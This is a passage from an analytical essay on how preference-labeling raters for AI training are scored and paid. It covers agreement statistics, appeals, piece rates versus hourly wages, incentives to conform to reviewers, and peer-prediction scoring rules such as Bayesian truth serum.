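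A rater who always clicks on the longer answer without reading would match this reviewer 85 times out of 100, three more than the rater in the table, and so would rank higher on raw agreement. That rater's kappa is zero, however, because chance agreement is also 85 percent. Scale AI's raters were exploiting the same weakness when they picked the longest continuation.

Khan cites a common rule of thumb that data are reliable when a coefficient like kappa is at least 0.80, and says the usual pass mark for gold questions is 80 to 90 percent. The two thresholds measure different things. With the totals in the table, the rater and the reviewer would have to agree on about 95 pairs for kappa to reach 0.80.

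Kappa doesn't correct for errors that the rater and reviewer both make. In some of the 76 pairs where both chose the longer answer, that answer may contain a wrong city that neither noticed, and these pairs still count as agreement. When they disagree, kappa also doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose the rater chose the shorter answer in nine pairs because the longer one contained an error that the reviewer missed. If the reviewer had caught those errors, the two would have agreed on 91 pairs instead of 82.

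Many projects use a graded scale, so agreement scores depend on what counts as a match. Mercor proposes a five-point scale, from "A is much better" through "no preference" to "B is much better". If only identical labels count and a reviewer finds A much better, a rater who finds A slightly better scores the same as one who chooses B. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for labels that are close but not identical.

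Agreement also depends on the task. Mercor's *What is Data Labeling & Why is it Important for AI?* gives the example of two people who agree on 95 percent of pictures of cats and dogs, but only 60 percent of decisions about whether a post is mildly toxic or acceptable. It lists ambiguous guidelines, a hard task, and raters who lack the necessary knowledge as possible causes of low agreement. Only the last is about the raters. A vendor that applies the same minimum score to every project would remove more people from the hard ones.

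### How dataset builders use agreement

Dataset builders can choose raters by how well they agree with a trusted standard, as the Polish project PLLuM did. For the GPT-2 work, OpenAI's researchers supplied such a standard by labeling a small sample themselves. Scale AI had its workers label the same sample again every day and set up an alert in case their quality fell too low. This held raters to the judgment of the people who would use the labels, which is sensible if the aim is to capture what those people want. It helps with subtle errors only to the extent that the researchers looked for them.

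NVIDIA used agreement to choose labels, keeping the three closest to each other for each pair of answers. Suppose three raters find the first answer slightly better, while two find the second much better because they noticed an error in the first. NVIDIA would keep the three identical labels and drop the other two, so the dataset would record a slight preference for the first answer, even though an average of all five labels would favor the second.

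The same rule also protects the data against two careless raters. The written reasons could help distinguish careless raters from those who have found an error, since a rater who has found one will probably mention it. This kind of filtering does not harm outvoted raters unless the vendor also counts the disagreement in their scores. Mercor advises customers to document disagreements instead of "forcing false consensus". Documenting them would at least keep the two dissenting labels available for a later check.

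### What raters gain or lose by their scores

A low score usually costs a rater access to tasks. On Appen's platform, workers who fall below the minimum accuracy have to leave the job, and the customer's final output excludes their judgments, according to Appen's *Quality Management*. One of Toloka's sample rules bans workers from a project if they match the majority less than 65 percent of the time. It can apply after only three answers, so two mismatches in the first three are enough for a ban. Another imposes a 30-day block on anyone below 40 percent. Toloka can also ban people from the entire platform for breaking its rules, and its examples include using bots and "making lots of mistakes."

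As on Outlier, a rater can also lose the pay for a finished task if it is rejected. CrowdGen tells workers that most projects pay only for accepted submissions. Toloka doesn't pay for tasks that the customer rejects, and the worker can't redo them.

High scores bring better pay or better work. Toloka encourages customers to pay skilled workers more and lets them automatically accept all work from anyone who has, for example, completed more than 80 percent of tasks correctly. Scale AI's Outlier platform offers projects based on a worker's background and past work, and workers who do well on basic coding evaluations can move on to more complex projects. In the GPT-2 work, the most trusted raters also produced the answer key for everyone else. If vendors choose trusted raters by their agreement scores, the raters who set the standard will be those who already agreed with it.

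Some rules discourage rushing. In an example from Toloka, a task takes at least 15 seconds, and the customer suspends anyone who submits three out of ten assignments faster than that. Customers can also restrict workers who skip several pages of tasks in a row, which makes it harder to pick out the easy ones. These limits stop the most obvious careless clicking, but a rater who reads both answers and looks nothing up would easily pass.

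Raters who are employees can lose their jobs if they keep missing targets. Fairwork (2025) surveyed 129 of the roughly 1,400 data workers at Appen's site in Imus, in the Philippines, where staff label data and moderate content for a fixed monthly wage. One in five said they struggled to meet their targets for output and quality, and that supervisors reprimanded them when they failed. Workers who repeatedly miss targets can face warnings, an improvement program and eventually dismissal. Participation was voluntary, and Fairwork did not aim for a representative sample.

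### What raters know about their scores

Some figures on this come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. The union organizes some of these workers and campaigns for better conditions, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The respondents included search raters and content writers as well as people who evaluate language models.

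Only 14 percent said their employer's metrics for remaining in good standing were completely clear, while 50 percent called them somewhat unclear and 36 percent very unclear. Those three answers account for everyone, so a person with one small doubt may have had to choose "somewhat unclear". Thirty-one percent said they had been suspended, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension. The text describes the 31 percent as "nearly a quarter", so one of the two is a mistake. Fifty-three percent said they received no pay for the tests they took to qualify for work.

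These percentages can't be generalized to all raters, but the platforms' own rules make some of the complaints plausible. When a customer bans a worker under Toloka's majority rule, only the customer can see the reason. Secrecy is meant to stop cheats from learning exactly what triggers a rule and then avoiding it. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers hear this explanation when they ask about suspensions. But without a reason, an honest rater can't tell whether the problem was a careless answer, a slow one or an unpopular one.

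### Who checks the reviewers?

Scale AI tests reviewers as well as raters. On Rapid, when an auditor rejects and corrects a piece of work, the faulty version can be given to reviewers as a test, and they have to fix it. This shows whether reviewers catch mistakes, but the test leaves out work that the auditor accepted unchanged, so a reviewer who tends to overturn correct labels could do well on it. Raters who find subtle errors need protection from that kind of reviewer in particular.

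In the GPT-2 project, staff audited raters whose scores were close to the cut-off, to check whether the system was removing good raters or keeping bad ones. This uses auditors' time efficiently, but a careful rater who often disagreed with the answer key could score well below the cut-off, and these audits would miss them.

A reviewer may also know less than the rater. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their responses. Mercor also warns that when generalists label specialist material, their errors look plausible to other non-experts and so tend to survive review.

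### Explaining a disagreement

On Appen's platform, workers can contest a gold question and give a reason. If the customer then changes the answer or disables the question, Appen recalculates the scores, and workers who failed because of it can return to work. A rater who had spotted the wrong city could correct the answer key for everyone this way. But customers can hide the answers to stop workers from sharing them. Workers then don't know that the item was a test, so they have no reason to contest it.

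Toloka says its workers can appeal a rejected task within seven days but must file a separate appeal for each one. The appeal goes to the customer who rejected the task. According to Toloka's *You started a pool with manual review*, workers don't have to explain in the appeal why the customer should accept the work. CrowdGen asks workers to open a ticket and says they can typically expect a response in three to five business days. At a hypothetical rate of $2 for a six-minute comparison, an appeal that takes ten minutes to write uses more time than the payment is worth, even if it succeeds, so appealing makes sense only if the rejection also threatens the rater's score.

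The business expert at Outlier had to appeal as well. This worker said managers often avoided handling a proper appeal by telling people to raise their average with more good work. If a rater has 18 of 20 tasks accepted, ten more acceptances raise the score from 90 to 93 percent, but the disputed label stays as the reviewer left it. Another former Outlier worker was suspended without pay for three months and received what looked like an automated reply from support. A manager the worker happened to know eventually restored the account.

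Khan's team in Mozambique returned flawed work to the person who had done it, with the reviewer's comments, and reviewers never changed the work themselves. This lets the worker reply before the label becomes final, though it takes both the worker and the reviewer more time. Appen improved its appeals procedure for employees during Fairwork's assessment and received both available points for management. The assessment covered the staff at Imus, not the crowd of more than a million workers that Appen says it can draw on.

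## Does paying by the task make raters hurry?

At $1.50 a comparison, a rater who reads both answers and chooses in five minutes earns $18 an hour. A rater who spends twelve minutes on each, looking up dates and places, earns $7.50. Working at the faster pace, this rater could earn $2.10 in the seven extra minutes, more than the comparison pays. If no other work is waiting, the extra checking takes effort but doesn't reduce the rater's earnings.

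If the customer pays for every careful label but rejects some hurried ones, hurrying still earns raters more per hour until the customer rejects 58 percent of the hurried labels. Raters may take care for other reasons, such as pride in the work or fear of losing access to it, so we can't infer from this calculation how many of them hurry.

### Why paying for quantity can reduce quality

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explained why an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. Their argument applies to jobs with several parts. A rater, for example, has to get through comparisons and also has to check them. In a simple version, the rater's pay is

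$$w = \beta + \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2$$

where *x*₁ is the number of labels, *x*₂ is some measure of their quality, and β is a fixed payment. The two α's are what the rater earns for one more unit of each. A plain piece rate of $1.50 sets α₁ to 1.50 and everything else to zero.

If a minute of checking is as tiring as a minute of completing comparisons, the rater does best to spend each minute on whichever pays more. Checking pays nothing, so the rater does only as much of it as acceptance requires. Paying for quality too would solve the problem, but that requires a good measure of quality. Without one, the employer can reduce the reward for quantity instead. On a fixed wage, the rater gains nothing by choosing speed over checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without extra pay, and a rater like that can divide the effort between speed and checking as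 the employer asks.

In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, Holmstrom gave the example of teachers, who may spend too little time on things like creativity if their pay depends mainly on test scores. "Quantity is easy to measure, quality is harder," he said.

The argument fits preference labeling best when a rater needs to search for an error. Searching takes time the rater could spend on the next comparison, and the customer often can't tell whether the rater searched. The argument fits less well when the choice is a matter of taste, since a second reading may not change the label.

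Some economists dispute the prediction. The 2012 blog post *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems* summarizes a paper in which Al-Ubaydli, Andersen, Gneezy and List argue that workers may take a piece rate as a sign that their employer is good at monitoring in general. Workers may then take care over quality in case the employer is watching that too. A new rater who has heard about hidden gold questions might well think this way, but a rater who has submitted hundreds of labels without looking anything up, and has never had one rejected, probably wouldn't.

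### Three reasons why the average time can fall

If a vendor switches from hourly pay to a piece rate and the average time per comparison falls, raters may be hurrying. They may instead be choosing easier comparisons, or the slower raters may have left.

The average time per comparison can fall even if raters don't hurry. Suppose half of a project's comparisons take a careful rater six minutes and the other half take twelve, for an average of nine. If raters rush and spend four minutes on the short ones and eight on the long ones, the average falls to six. It also falls to six if they work as carefully as before but skip the long ones. The same drop could occur if half the raters averaged six minutes and the other half twelve, and the slower half quit.

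Raters who rush miss more errors throughout the data. If raters avoid long comparisons, the developer gets too few labels on long answers, though those labels may be excellent. If slower raters leave, the effect depends on whether they were slow because they checked more or because they were less able.

Records of working time rarely show whether paying by the task makes raters hurry. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) describes a labeling job on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, that paid 32 cents a task. The researchers expected a task to take about 130 seconds, which would pay $8.86 an hour. Median hourly earnings were $7.48, or about 154 seconds a task, and earnings varied widely. The paper suggests that some workers may have been more capable than others, or may have sacrificed quality for speed while still passing the checks.

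### The windshield installers

The best-known study of a switch to piece rates is *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996), which examined Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windshields in the United States. Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates during 1994 and 1995. It paid about $20 per window and guaranteed about $11 an hour to anyone whose piece-rate earnings came to less. Lazear analyzed monthly records of 3,707 installers over 19 months. Many had worked under both systems, so he could compare the same person before and after the change.

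Average output rose from 2.69 windows per eight-hour day to 3.23. Lazear puts the gain at 36 percent after adjusting for differences between months and years. When he compares each installer only with his or her own earlier record, the gain is 20 percent, which he attributes to the incentive. The rest came from changes in the workforce and the order in which Safelite introduced the scheme. The published version of the study, Lazear (2000), gives the overall gain as 44 percent. Most of the difference is probably because the 36 percent figure from 1996 is a coefficient of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a rise of about 43 percent.

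The same installer's pay rose by 9.6 percent, while the labor cost of each window fell from $44.48 to $35.23. Both sides seem to have gained, provided that installers weren't doing worse work. Lazear gives no figures on quality in the 1996 paper, but he explains why Safelite could control it. A badly fitted windshield usually broke soon afterward, and the company knew who had installed it. That installer had to buy new glass and fit it unpaid. Safelite also had randomly chosen colleagues do the repairs for no pay, so careless installers came under pressure from the rest of the shop.

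Lazear himself says the case for piece rates was especially strong at Safelite because the company could measure output easily and trace faults to the person responsible. If a rater prefers an answer that names the wrong city, the mistake causes no visible fault, and the label goes into the training data with thousands of others. Lazear's study is good evidence that people work faster on piece rates, but it doesn't show how piece rates affect errors that nobody notices.

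Lazear also points out that an hourly wage with a minimum level of output is a kind of performance pay, so the time targets some vendors set for hourly raters can have an effect similar to that of paying by the task.

### Experiments with online workers

Mechanical Turk is a natural place to study piece rates because customers there set a price per task. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a minimum price of one cent, however long the task takes, and median earnings of $1.77 an hour. It describes earlier research as divided on whether paying more than the minimum wage improves quality.

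Mason and Watts ran two experiments and found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. They attribute this to anchoring. Workers who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than workers who were paid less. But a quota, under which workers have to finish a set amount to get paid, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. Both schemes pay for output, so the comparison is little evidence about hourly wages.

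Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested a task much closer to looking for subtle errors. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers a base of 50 cents to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some workers learned, after accepting the job, that they would earn another dollar if they found 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found. On average, they found 1.3 more mistakes than workers who were offered no bonus. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), but a follow-up experiment had a similar result. Workers on the fixed payment evidently missed mistakes they could have found.

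Another group received the extra dollar whatever they found, and they also found 1.3 more mistakes than workers paid 50 cents. Paying this group cost $1.50 per worker, compared with an average of 97 cents when workers had to earn the bonus.

Ho and colleagues also promised some workers the basic payment if they found just one mistake, and put a mistake near the top of the article. Without a bonus, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers who had no such promise. It seems that people usually take some care because they fear rejection. Ho and colleagues express this as a formula for what a worker expects to gain by aiming for quality *q*:

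$$U(q) = p \, \Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b \, \Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here *p* is the basic payment, *b* the bonus and *c* the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses about what the customer will accept or reward. If a rater thinks that checking raises the chance of acceptance from 90 to 95 percent, the check is worth 7.5 cents at $1.50 a comparison and 15 cents at $3. A higher price can encourage care even when extra minutes are unpaid, which may be why the workers who received the unconditional dollar did better. But both amounts are far below the $2.10 that seven minutes cost the rater at the start of this section.

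Ho and colleagues think that workers in earlier studies responded less to higher pay because the tasks were easy or the instructions made the required standard clear. A generous piece rate may reduce the pressure to hurry, but it still rewards speed. In one example in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), researchers paid $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets meant to take at most 15 minutes. They chose this rate, at least $25 an hour, partly to reduce the pressure to hurry. Workers could earn a decent income at a comfortable pace, but someone who finished in ten minutes would have earned $37.50 an hour.

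### When more time helps

A bonus for accuracy can help only if workers can improve their answers by trying harder. In the proofreading experiment, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. In a second task, spotting differences between pairs of pictures, workers who took longer also did better, and those who could earn a bonus did better than everyone else, including people who received the same maximum amount unconditionally. But when workers transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech, those who took longer were no more accurate, and bonuses made little or no difference.

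Finding a factual error, such as a wrong city, is more like proofreading, where extra time helps. Deciding which of two poems is better may be more like making out a strong accent, where extra time doesn't help much. If so, a piece rate would lower quality mostly on comparisons that contain a checkable fact. Ho and colleagues recommend a small trial at a fixed price to see whether slower workers do better. Before deciding how to pay for a project, a vendor could run such a trial using gold questions that contain subtle errors.

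The size of the bonus also matters. A five-cent bonus made almost no difference to proofreading, while each additional dollar led workers to find about 1.4 more mistakes. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But Ho and colleagues point out that the smallest bonus in that study was already four times the basic payment, and that every worker could earn one. They also cite research by Harris in which a performance bonus led people to spend more time judging the relevance of résumés and to judge it better. This is encouraging because the task resembles preference labeling.

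Researchers who run experiments on data labeling have mostly asked similar questions. For *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), researchers paid 307 people £4.50 to label images and offered some of them another £3 for higher accuracy. Clear rules and higher pay both improved performance. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) used preference labeling, but with a fixed payment and a bonus for passing gold questions.

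A more recent project, *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), openly rewarded speed. It tests AI agents on long office tasks, and it paid people a daily salary to do the same tasks. Each day, the most efficient quarter of those whose work passed an expert check earned one and a half times the basic salary. Anyone whose first attempt failed had to revise it and received no score for that task. This rule penalized visibly rushed work, but the experts couldn't verify every detail, so a worker who overlooked a subtle error could still pass and finish ahead of one who took the time to find it.

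None of these experiments randomly assigned raters to an hourly wage or a piece rate. They suggest that raters miss some errors when they are paid a fixed amount per task, but they don't show how many more errors raters would find on hourly pay.

### Choosing the easier comparisons

Raters paid by the task can earn more without rushing by picking the easier tasks, as Mercor warns. In the project where short comparisons take six minutes and long ones twelve, a careful rater paid $1.50 for each earns $10 an hour by accepting them as they come and $15 by doing only the short ones. Paying $3 for the long ones would remove the advantage, but the vendor would have to know beforehand how long each comparison takes. An answer's length is a poor guide, because two lines may contain a claim that takes ten minutes to check.

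If Ho and colleagues had posted one job at 50 cents and another at $1.50, most workers would have chosen the better-paid one, and the two groups might have differed from the start. For the picture task, they therefore recruited workers first, assigned them to groups at random, and showed each person only one version of the job. This method isolates the effect of pay on effort, but it also removes the choice between tasks that many raters have in ordinary work.

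Some commercial projects let raters choose their tasks. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and rate several possible replies. They select tasks from a dashboard but see the user's prompt only after clicking on one. This makes it harder to pick easy comparisons, unless raters can back out after reading the prompt or the dashboard gives some hint of what each task involves.

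### Who can afford to stay

Over time, a pay system also affects who does the work. After Safelite introduced piece rates, the share of installers leaving each month rose by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly a fifth, but it did not rise among the most productive installers. Lazear's explanation is that piece rates let fast workers earn more than slow ones, which an hourly wage does not.

One of the better arguments for piece rates in preference labeling is that they reward raters who work faster because they know the subject. A football historian may notice at once that a response names the wrong city and finish in five minutes, while another rater needs twelve minutes and a search engine. Both labels are right, but the piece rate pays the historian more than twice as much per hour. A vendor that pays everyone the same hourly wage may find it harder to keep knowledgeable raters.

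But a rater who never checks anything also finishes in five minutes and earns the same $18. Safelite could tell fast, skilled installers from fast, careless ones because bad installations came back. Where a vendor can't tell them apart, a piece rate will attract both skilled and careless fast raters and drive away people who are slow because they look things up. A short experiment would miss this effect because it ends before anyone gets discouraged and leaves.

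### Protecting future work

Many raters hope to keep working on a project for weeks or months, which gives them a reason to be careful that they wouldn't get from a single payment. Mechanical Turk workers need a high approval rate to get tasks. On one emotion-labeling project, workers contacted the researchers when a problem with the task threatened their approval rates.

Suppose a careful rater earns $7.50 an hour and can expect 400 hours on a project, for a total of $3,000. A hurried rater earns $18 an hour but loses access after 100 hours, for a total of $1,800. The careful rater earns more unless the hurried one can spend the other 300 hours on work that pays more than $4 an hour. The threat of losing access is therefore strongest for people with few alternatives, and it works only if the vendor notices hurried work.

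Raters paid by the task have less reason to give up income now by working slowly for a good record if they expect to lose their work even when they are careful. Futurism reports that Mercor suddenly dismissed thousands of data labelers and then hired them back for a similar project at considerably lower pay.

### Using AI to save time

Raters can also save time by asking an AI model to choose the better answer or write the explanation. If this cuts a comparison to one minute, a rater paid $1.50 per comparison earns $90 an hour. The label may still be right, since an AI model could well spot the wrong city. But the developer has paid for a person's judgment and received something it could have produced itself for much less.

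*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects and on internal documents, one of which says that projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but this is one worker's impression, and Cox gives no count. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. Futurism reports that a Mercor spokeswoman also told the *Wall Street Journal* that some contractors had used AI to rate AI outputs.

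The instructions tell reviewers to look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. Reviewers may not use detection software, which the document calls unreliable, and they must not tell raters what made them suspicious. Treating fast work as a warning sign gives raters a reason to slow down, or at least to wait before submitting.

Low piece rates can't fully explain shortcuts like this. Reviewers on Project Lily reportedly earn over $50 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which relays 404 Media's reporting. One of them called the work "very rote". IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* also reports pay above $50 an hour on some assignments. The dismissed contractors may have worked on other projects for less. But the one who admitted using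 AI and told Cox why talked about the work itself, saying it brought no joy and that they had "just needed a little boost".

Raters paid by the hour don't earn more by finishing a comparison sooner, but using AI can still make the hour less tiring. A time cap would add a financial motive, but it's unclear from the reported rates whether these projects have a time cap.

Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Choosing at random is the fastest way to rate, but this contractor attributed it to indifference and hostility to the work. Paying more per label, or paying by the hour, might do little to change that.

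### What hourly pay buys

At an hourly wage of $18, a twelve-minute comparison costs $3.60 in wages, whether the rater spends the last seven minutes checking or idle. Safelite's experience suggests that such slack can be large, since the same installers fitted noticeably more windows once they were on piece rates. If raters have as much slack, some of the extra time a developer pays for will produce no extra checking.

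Vendors' time tracking may reveal an idle rater. But a rater who spends twelve minutes rereading two well-written answers also looks busy, and may never think to look up the city.

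## When does agreement scoring make it pay to conform?

A rater who does look up the city still has to decide which answer to choose. In the earlier pair, the more polished answer puts the Euro 2024 final in Munich, and the plainer one gives the correct city, Berlin. Suppose this mistake makes the plainer answer the better one. A reviewer then judges the same pair without seeing the rater's label. Reviewers on this hypothetical project catch such mistakes 30 percent of the time, and when they miss one, they choose the polished answer.

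The two labels match with probability 0.3 if the rater reports the mistake by choosing the plainer answer, and 0.7 if the rater stays silent and chooses the polished one.

Now suppose the vendor has no reviewer and scores each of three raters by whether they are in the majority. The other two each catch the mistake 30 percent of the time, independently of each other. A rater who reports it is in the majority if at least one of them also caught it, with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. A rater who stays silent is in the majority unless both caught it, with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Both probabilities are higher than with a single reviewer, but the gap between them is still 40 percentage points.

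The last column of the table assumes that 5 percent of a project's items are like this one and that the rater finds the mistake in all of them.

| What the vendor compares the label with | Match if the rater reports | Match if the rater stays silent | Silence adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 70% | 2.0 points |
| Majority of three raters | 51% | 91% | 2.0 points |
| Majority of five raters | 35% | 92% | 2.8 points |

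Adding raters makes the problem worse here, because with five raters, one who catches the mistake needs at least two others to catch it too before the plainer answer can win.

A two-point drop in agreement matters most to raters near a cut-off. Suppose a vendor removes anyone who matches the reviewer on fewer than 85 of 100 items. A rater who reports mistakes and averages 86 percent agreement would fail about one time in three. If the same rater stayed silent and averaged 88 percent, the chance of failing would be about one in seven. Raters who see only their overall score might never notice the effect, since luck typically moves a score on 100 items by three or four points. They would notice sooner if they saw each mismatch, because the reviewer would disagree with seven in ten of the mistakes they report.

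A rater who never looks anything up also chooses the polished answer and matches 70 percent of the time. A rater who plans to stay silent about mistakes therefore has no reason to check for them, and usually won't know of any to hide.

### The general condition

Let *q* be the probability, given everything the rater knows, that the reviewer will choose the answer the rater thinks is better. Reporting honestly produces a match with probability *q*, and choosing the other answer produces one with probability 1 − *q*. If a match is worth *b* to the rater, and honesty is worth *h* for other reasons, conforming pays when

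$$b(1 - 2q) > h$$

If the rater cares only about the score, *h* is zero and conforming pays whenever *q* is below one half. The same condition holds for a majority of three, because (1 − *q*²) − (1 − (1 − *q*)²) also equals 1 − 2*q*. If a match is worth 50 cents and *q* is 0.3, conforming earns the rater an extra 20 cents on average. Many people would give up 20 cents to avoid submitting a label they know is wrong, and some would worry that the pair is a gold question.

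The condition assumes that the reviewer doesn't see the rater's reasons and that a label either matches the reviewer's or doesn't. On a graded scale with partial credit, a rater can also hedge. Suppose the reviewer will label the polished answer "better" with probability 0.7 and the plainer one "better" with probability 0.3, and the vendor penalizes the squared distance between the two labels. On a scale like NVIDIA's, the rater minimizes the expected penalty by calling the polished answer "slightly better", which is still wrong but makes the pair look like a close call.

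A subtler assumption is that the reviewer is equally likely to find the mistake whether or not the rater has found it. Suppose half of the mistakes are easy, and raters and reviewers each catch 60 percent of them, while nobody catches the other half. Reviewers still catch 30 percent overall, but a rater who has found a mistake can infer that it is an easy one, so *q* is 0.6 and the rater does better by reporting it. If the catch rates are instead 50 percent for easy mistakes and 10 percent for hard ones, *q* is about 0.43 and the rater does slightly better by staying silent. The risk of being outvoted is greatest for raters who know they check things other people don't, because finding a mistake themselves gives them little reason to expect that others will.

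### When the reviewer reads the reasons

Suppose the rater writes, "The final was in Berlin, not Munich", and a reviewer who had missed the error looks it up and accepts the correction 80 percent of the time. Reporting the error now produces a match with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, compared with 0.7 for staying silent. If 5 percent of a project's items are like this, reporting adds 0.8 percentage points to the rater's score.

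If *a* is the probability that a reviewer who missed the mistake accepts the correction, reporting pays when

$$q + (1 - q)a > 1 - q, \quad \text{or} \quad a > \frac{1 - 2q}{1 - q}$$

A reviewer who catches 30 percent of mistakes on their own has to accept at least 57 percent of such corrections, and one who catches only 10 percent has to accept at least 89 percent.

When one rater writes a reason, it also changes other raters' odds of matching the reviewer on the same item. After the reviewer has read it, a rater who chose the polished answer matches the reviewer only 14 percent of the time.

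The reviewer has to check the rater's claim, or raters could raise their scores by inventing mistakes. Checking takes time, so a reviewer paid by the piece loses money by doing it. Checking is quicker when the rater's reason quotes the faulty sentence and names a source. Reviewers can also form their own opinion before they read the reason, as Scale AI's experts do on reasoning problems.

### Paying people to agree

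Researchers use the name *peer prediction* for the more general problem of how to pay people for honest reports when nobody can check the reports against the truth. The simplest rule, *output agreement*, pays two people when they give the same answer. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, credit the rule to von Ahn and Dabbish, who created the ESP game. The game showed two strangers the same picture online and gave them points when both typed the same word. They couldn't communicate, so naming something in the picture was a good strategy. The game also barred some words that earlier pairs had agreed on, to push players beyond the obvious ones. A vendor can't bar answers this way in preference labeling, because there are only two.

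Under output agreement, honesty is an *equilibrium* if each person thinks a peer is more likely to share their impression than to have the opposite one (*q* > 1/2). In an equilibrium, nobody gains by being the only one to change. Everyone giving the same answer regardless of what they saw is also an equilibrium, and it pays the maximum.

Frongillo and colleagues show that honest reporting can break down even when the condition seems to hold. In their example, each person's impression is the sum of two standard normal numbers, one shared by everyone and one unique to that person. People are told to report "high" if their impression is above 0.1 and "low" otherwise. On average, people above this threshold estimate a 64 percent chance that a peer is above it too. But someone whose impression is 0.11 estimates only a 48 percent chance, and so does better to say "low". As people just above the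 threshold switch, the effective threshold rises to 0.13, then 0.16, and eventually everyone says "low".

In this model, raters gradually stop using any label that they should apply to fewer than half of the items. "Contains a serious mistake" would be such a label on most projects. This is a prediction about people who adjust to one another over many tasks, and Frongillo and colleagues did not observe it in real raters.

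### Paying for a good prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a different rule in 2005. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarizes it as paying people according to how well their report predicts a randomly chosen peer's report. Under this rule, a rater can earn more by giving a label that the peer will probably not share.

Suppose that careful raters on a project choose the plainer answer in one pair out of eight. When one of them does so, a second careful rater makes the same choice 30 percent of the time. When one chooses the polished answer, the second chooses the plainer one only 10 percent of the time. The vendor knows these rates, so it treats the label "plainer" as a forecast that the peer has a 30 percent chance of choosing the plainer answer, and the label "polished" as a forecast of 10 percent. It pays $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. A rater who has found the mistake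 and believes that the true chance is 30 percent can expect

$$\text{report: } 1 - (0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2) = 0.79$$

$$\text{stay silent: } 1 - (0.3 \times 0.9^2 + 0.7 \times 0.1^2) = 0.75$$

Reporting pays four cents more, even though the peer will probably disagree.

To set the payments, the vendor has to know these rates, including how often raters catch mistakes that the vendor hasn't found. Raters also have to believe that the same rates hold. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls this shared belief unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method in practice. Raters also earn more in the equilibrium where everyone always chooses the polished answer, which pays each of them 99 cents per comparison, than in the one where everyone checks and reports honestly, which pays an average of 89.5 cents.

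The rule also gives raters little reason to check. With honest peers, a rater who always chooses the polished answer without checking averages 89 cents, half a cent less than a careful one. The seven minutes of checking in the last section cost a piece-rate rater $2.10. To make up for that, the vendor would have to raise the stake from $1 to $420 per comparison. It could subtract a fixed amount to keep average pay reasonable, but a rater's pay would still swing by hundreds of dollars from one comparison to the next.

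Cut-offs cause a further problem. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that the usual guarantees concern a person's average score and assume that each extra point is worth the same. Suppose a rater needs 95 cents on the next comparison to stay on a project. Reporting the mistake pays 91 cents at most, but saying nothing pays 99 cents if the peer chooses the polished answer, which happens 70 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that no existing rule naturally protected honesty in such cases without strong assumptions.

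### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

A vendor can use Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, without knowing any rates in advance. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer gets a high score if it is more common than people predicted. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. People also get points for accurate predictions.

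Suppose many raters judge the Munich pair, and 30 percent catch the mistake and choose the plainer answer. Knowing the mistake is easy to miss, they predict that 30 percent of raters will choose that answer. Everyone else predicts 10 percent. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 14 percent, so the plainer answer scores ln(0.30/0.139) = 0.77. The polished answer scores −0.18 because fewer people chose it than predicted. A correct minority can therefore earn more than the majority, which is impossible under plain agreement scoring.

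A mistaken minority can also earn more. If 30 percent of raters wrongly believe the final was in Munich, and few others expect that answer, they receive the same reward. The method also needs far more raters per item than the three to five in NVIDIA's project, because Prelec's guarantee requires the number of raters to grow without limit. Later versions work with as few as three people. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, note that one of these, the robust Bayesian truth serum, pays the maximum to people who all blindly give the same answer.

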